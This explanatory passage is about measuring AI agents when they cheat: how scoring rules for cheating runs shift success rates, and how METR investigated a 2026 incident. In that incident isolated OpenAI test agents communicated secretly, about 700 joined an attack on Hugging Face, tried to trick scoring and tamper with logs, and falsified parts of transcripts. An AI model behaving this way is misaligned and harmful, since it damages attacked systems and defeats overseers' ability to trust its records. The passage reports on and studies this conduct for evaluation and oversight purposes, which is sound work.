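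To see how the range can become so wide, suppose that on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 30% and fails in the other 30%.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% |
| Leave them out | 40 ÷ 70 ≈ 57% |
| Count them as successes | 70% |

The model's time horizon is shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure, and longer under either of the other rules. When success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a change of this size can greatly shift the task length at which the rate reaches 50%.

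The rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the job as instructed, which is what most users care about. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so this rule can understate its ability. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids bias only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones and the result is too high. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get the score, whether or not it cheats.

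Even a perfect grader couldn't determine which of these rules METR should use. But the grader would have to identify the cheating before METR could apply any rule except the last, so its errors would also affect the result. In the invented example, if the grader missed a third of the cheating, the success rate under the strictest rule would rise from 40% to 50%, enough to change whether the model had reached the time horizon.

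### Reading the records of the Hugging Face attack

In the largest of these cases, investigators had far more material than they could read. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices on six days between late July and mid-August.

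About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had a copy of these messages, along with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full reasoning.

Three people working eight hours a day for the six days would have had less than seven minutes per transcript, even if they had done nothing but read transcripts. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The investigators spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, though the sum also covered the messages and some experiments. By comparison, Apollo Research's best grader cost $0.42 per reading, on much shorter runs.

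The evidence for METR's findings varies in strength. The number of messages comes directly from the copy of the message board, but a model judged which category each message belonged to, such as requests for help or plans for the attack. METR found its classifier especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so it combined the two categories, making the figure less detailed but more likely to be right. METR estimates that at the attack's height, about 60% of the messages and files concerned it.

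For other questions, the investigators used small random samples. To find out how far one agent's influence extended, they checked 30 random runs and found that 9 had received assignments that could be traced back to that agent. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but even that range is enough to show that the agent was an important organizer.

The investigators corrected some mistakes as they spent more time and got better data. They first thought that a term used throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project, but on their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent. After the investigators' second report noted gaps in the transcripts, OpenAI supplied a more complete set, though a small part of the communication was still missing. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it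 evaluated, so even a careful reader who trusted those passages would have been misled.

Outside readers can check only some of this work. OpenAI let METR publish at most thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, while METR's private report contained more than a hundred. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The main findings, such as the message board and the agents' cooperation in the attack, rest on many messages and transcripts that agree with one another, so they would still hold if a model had misread a few. A claim that something never happened would be much weaker, because it would depend on whether the agents that did most of the reading had missed any instances.
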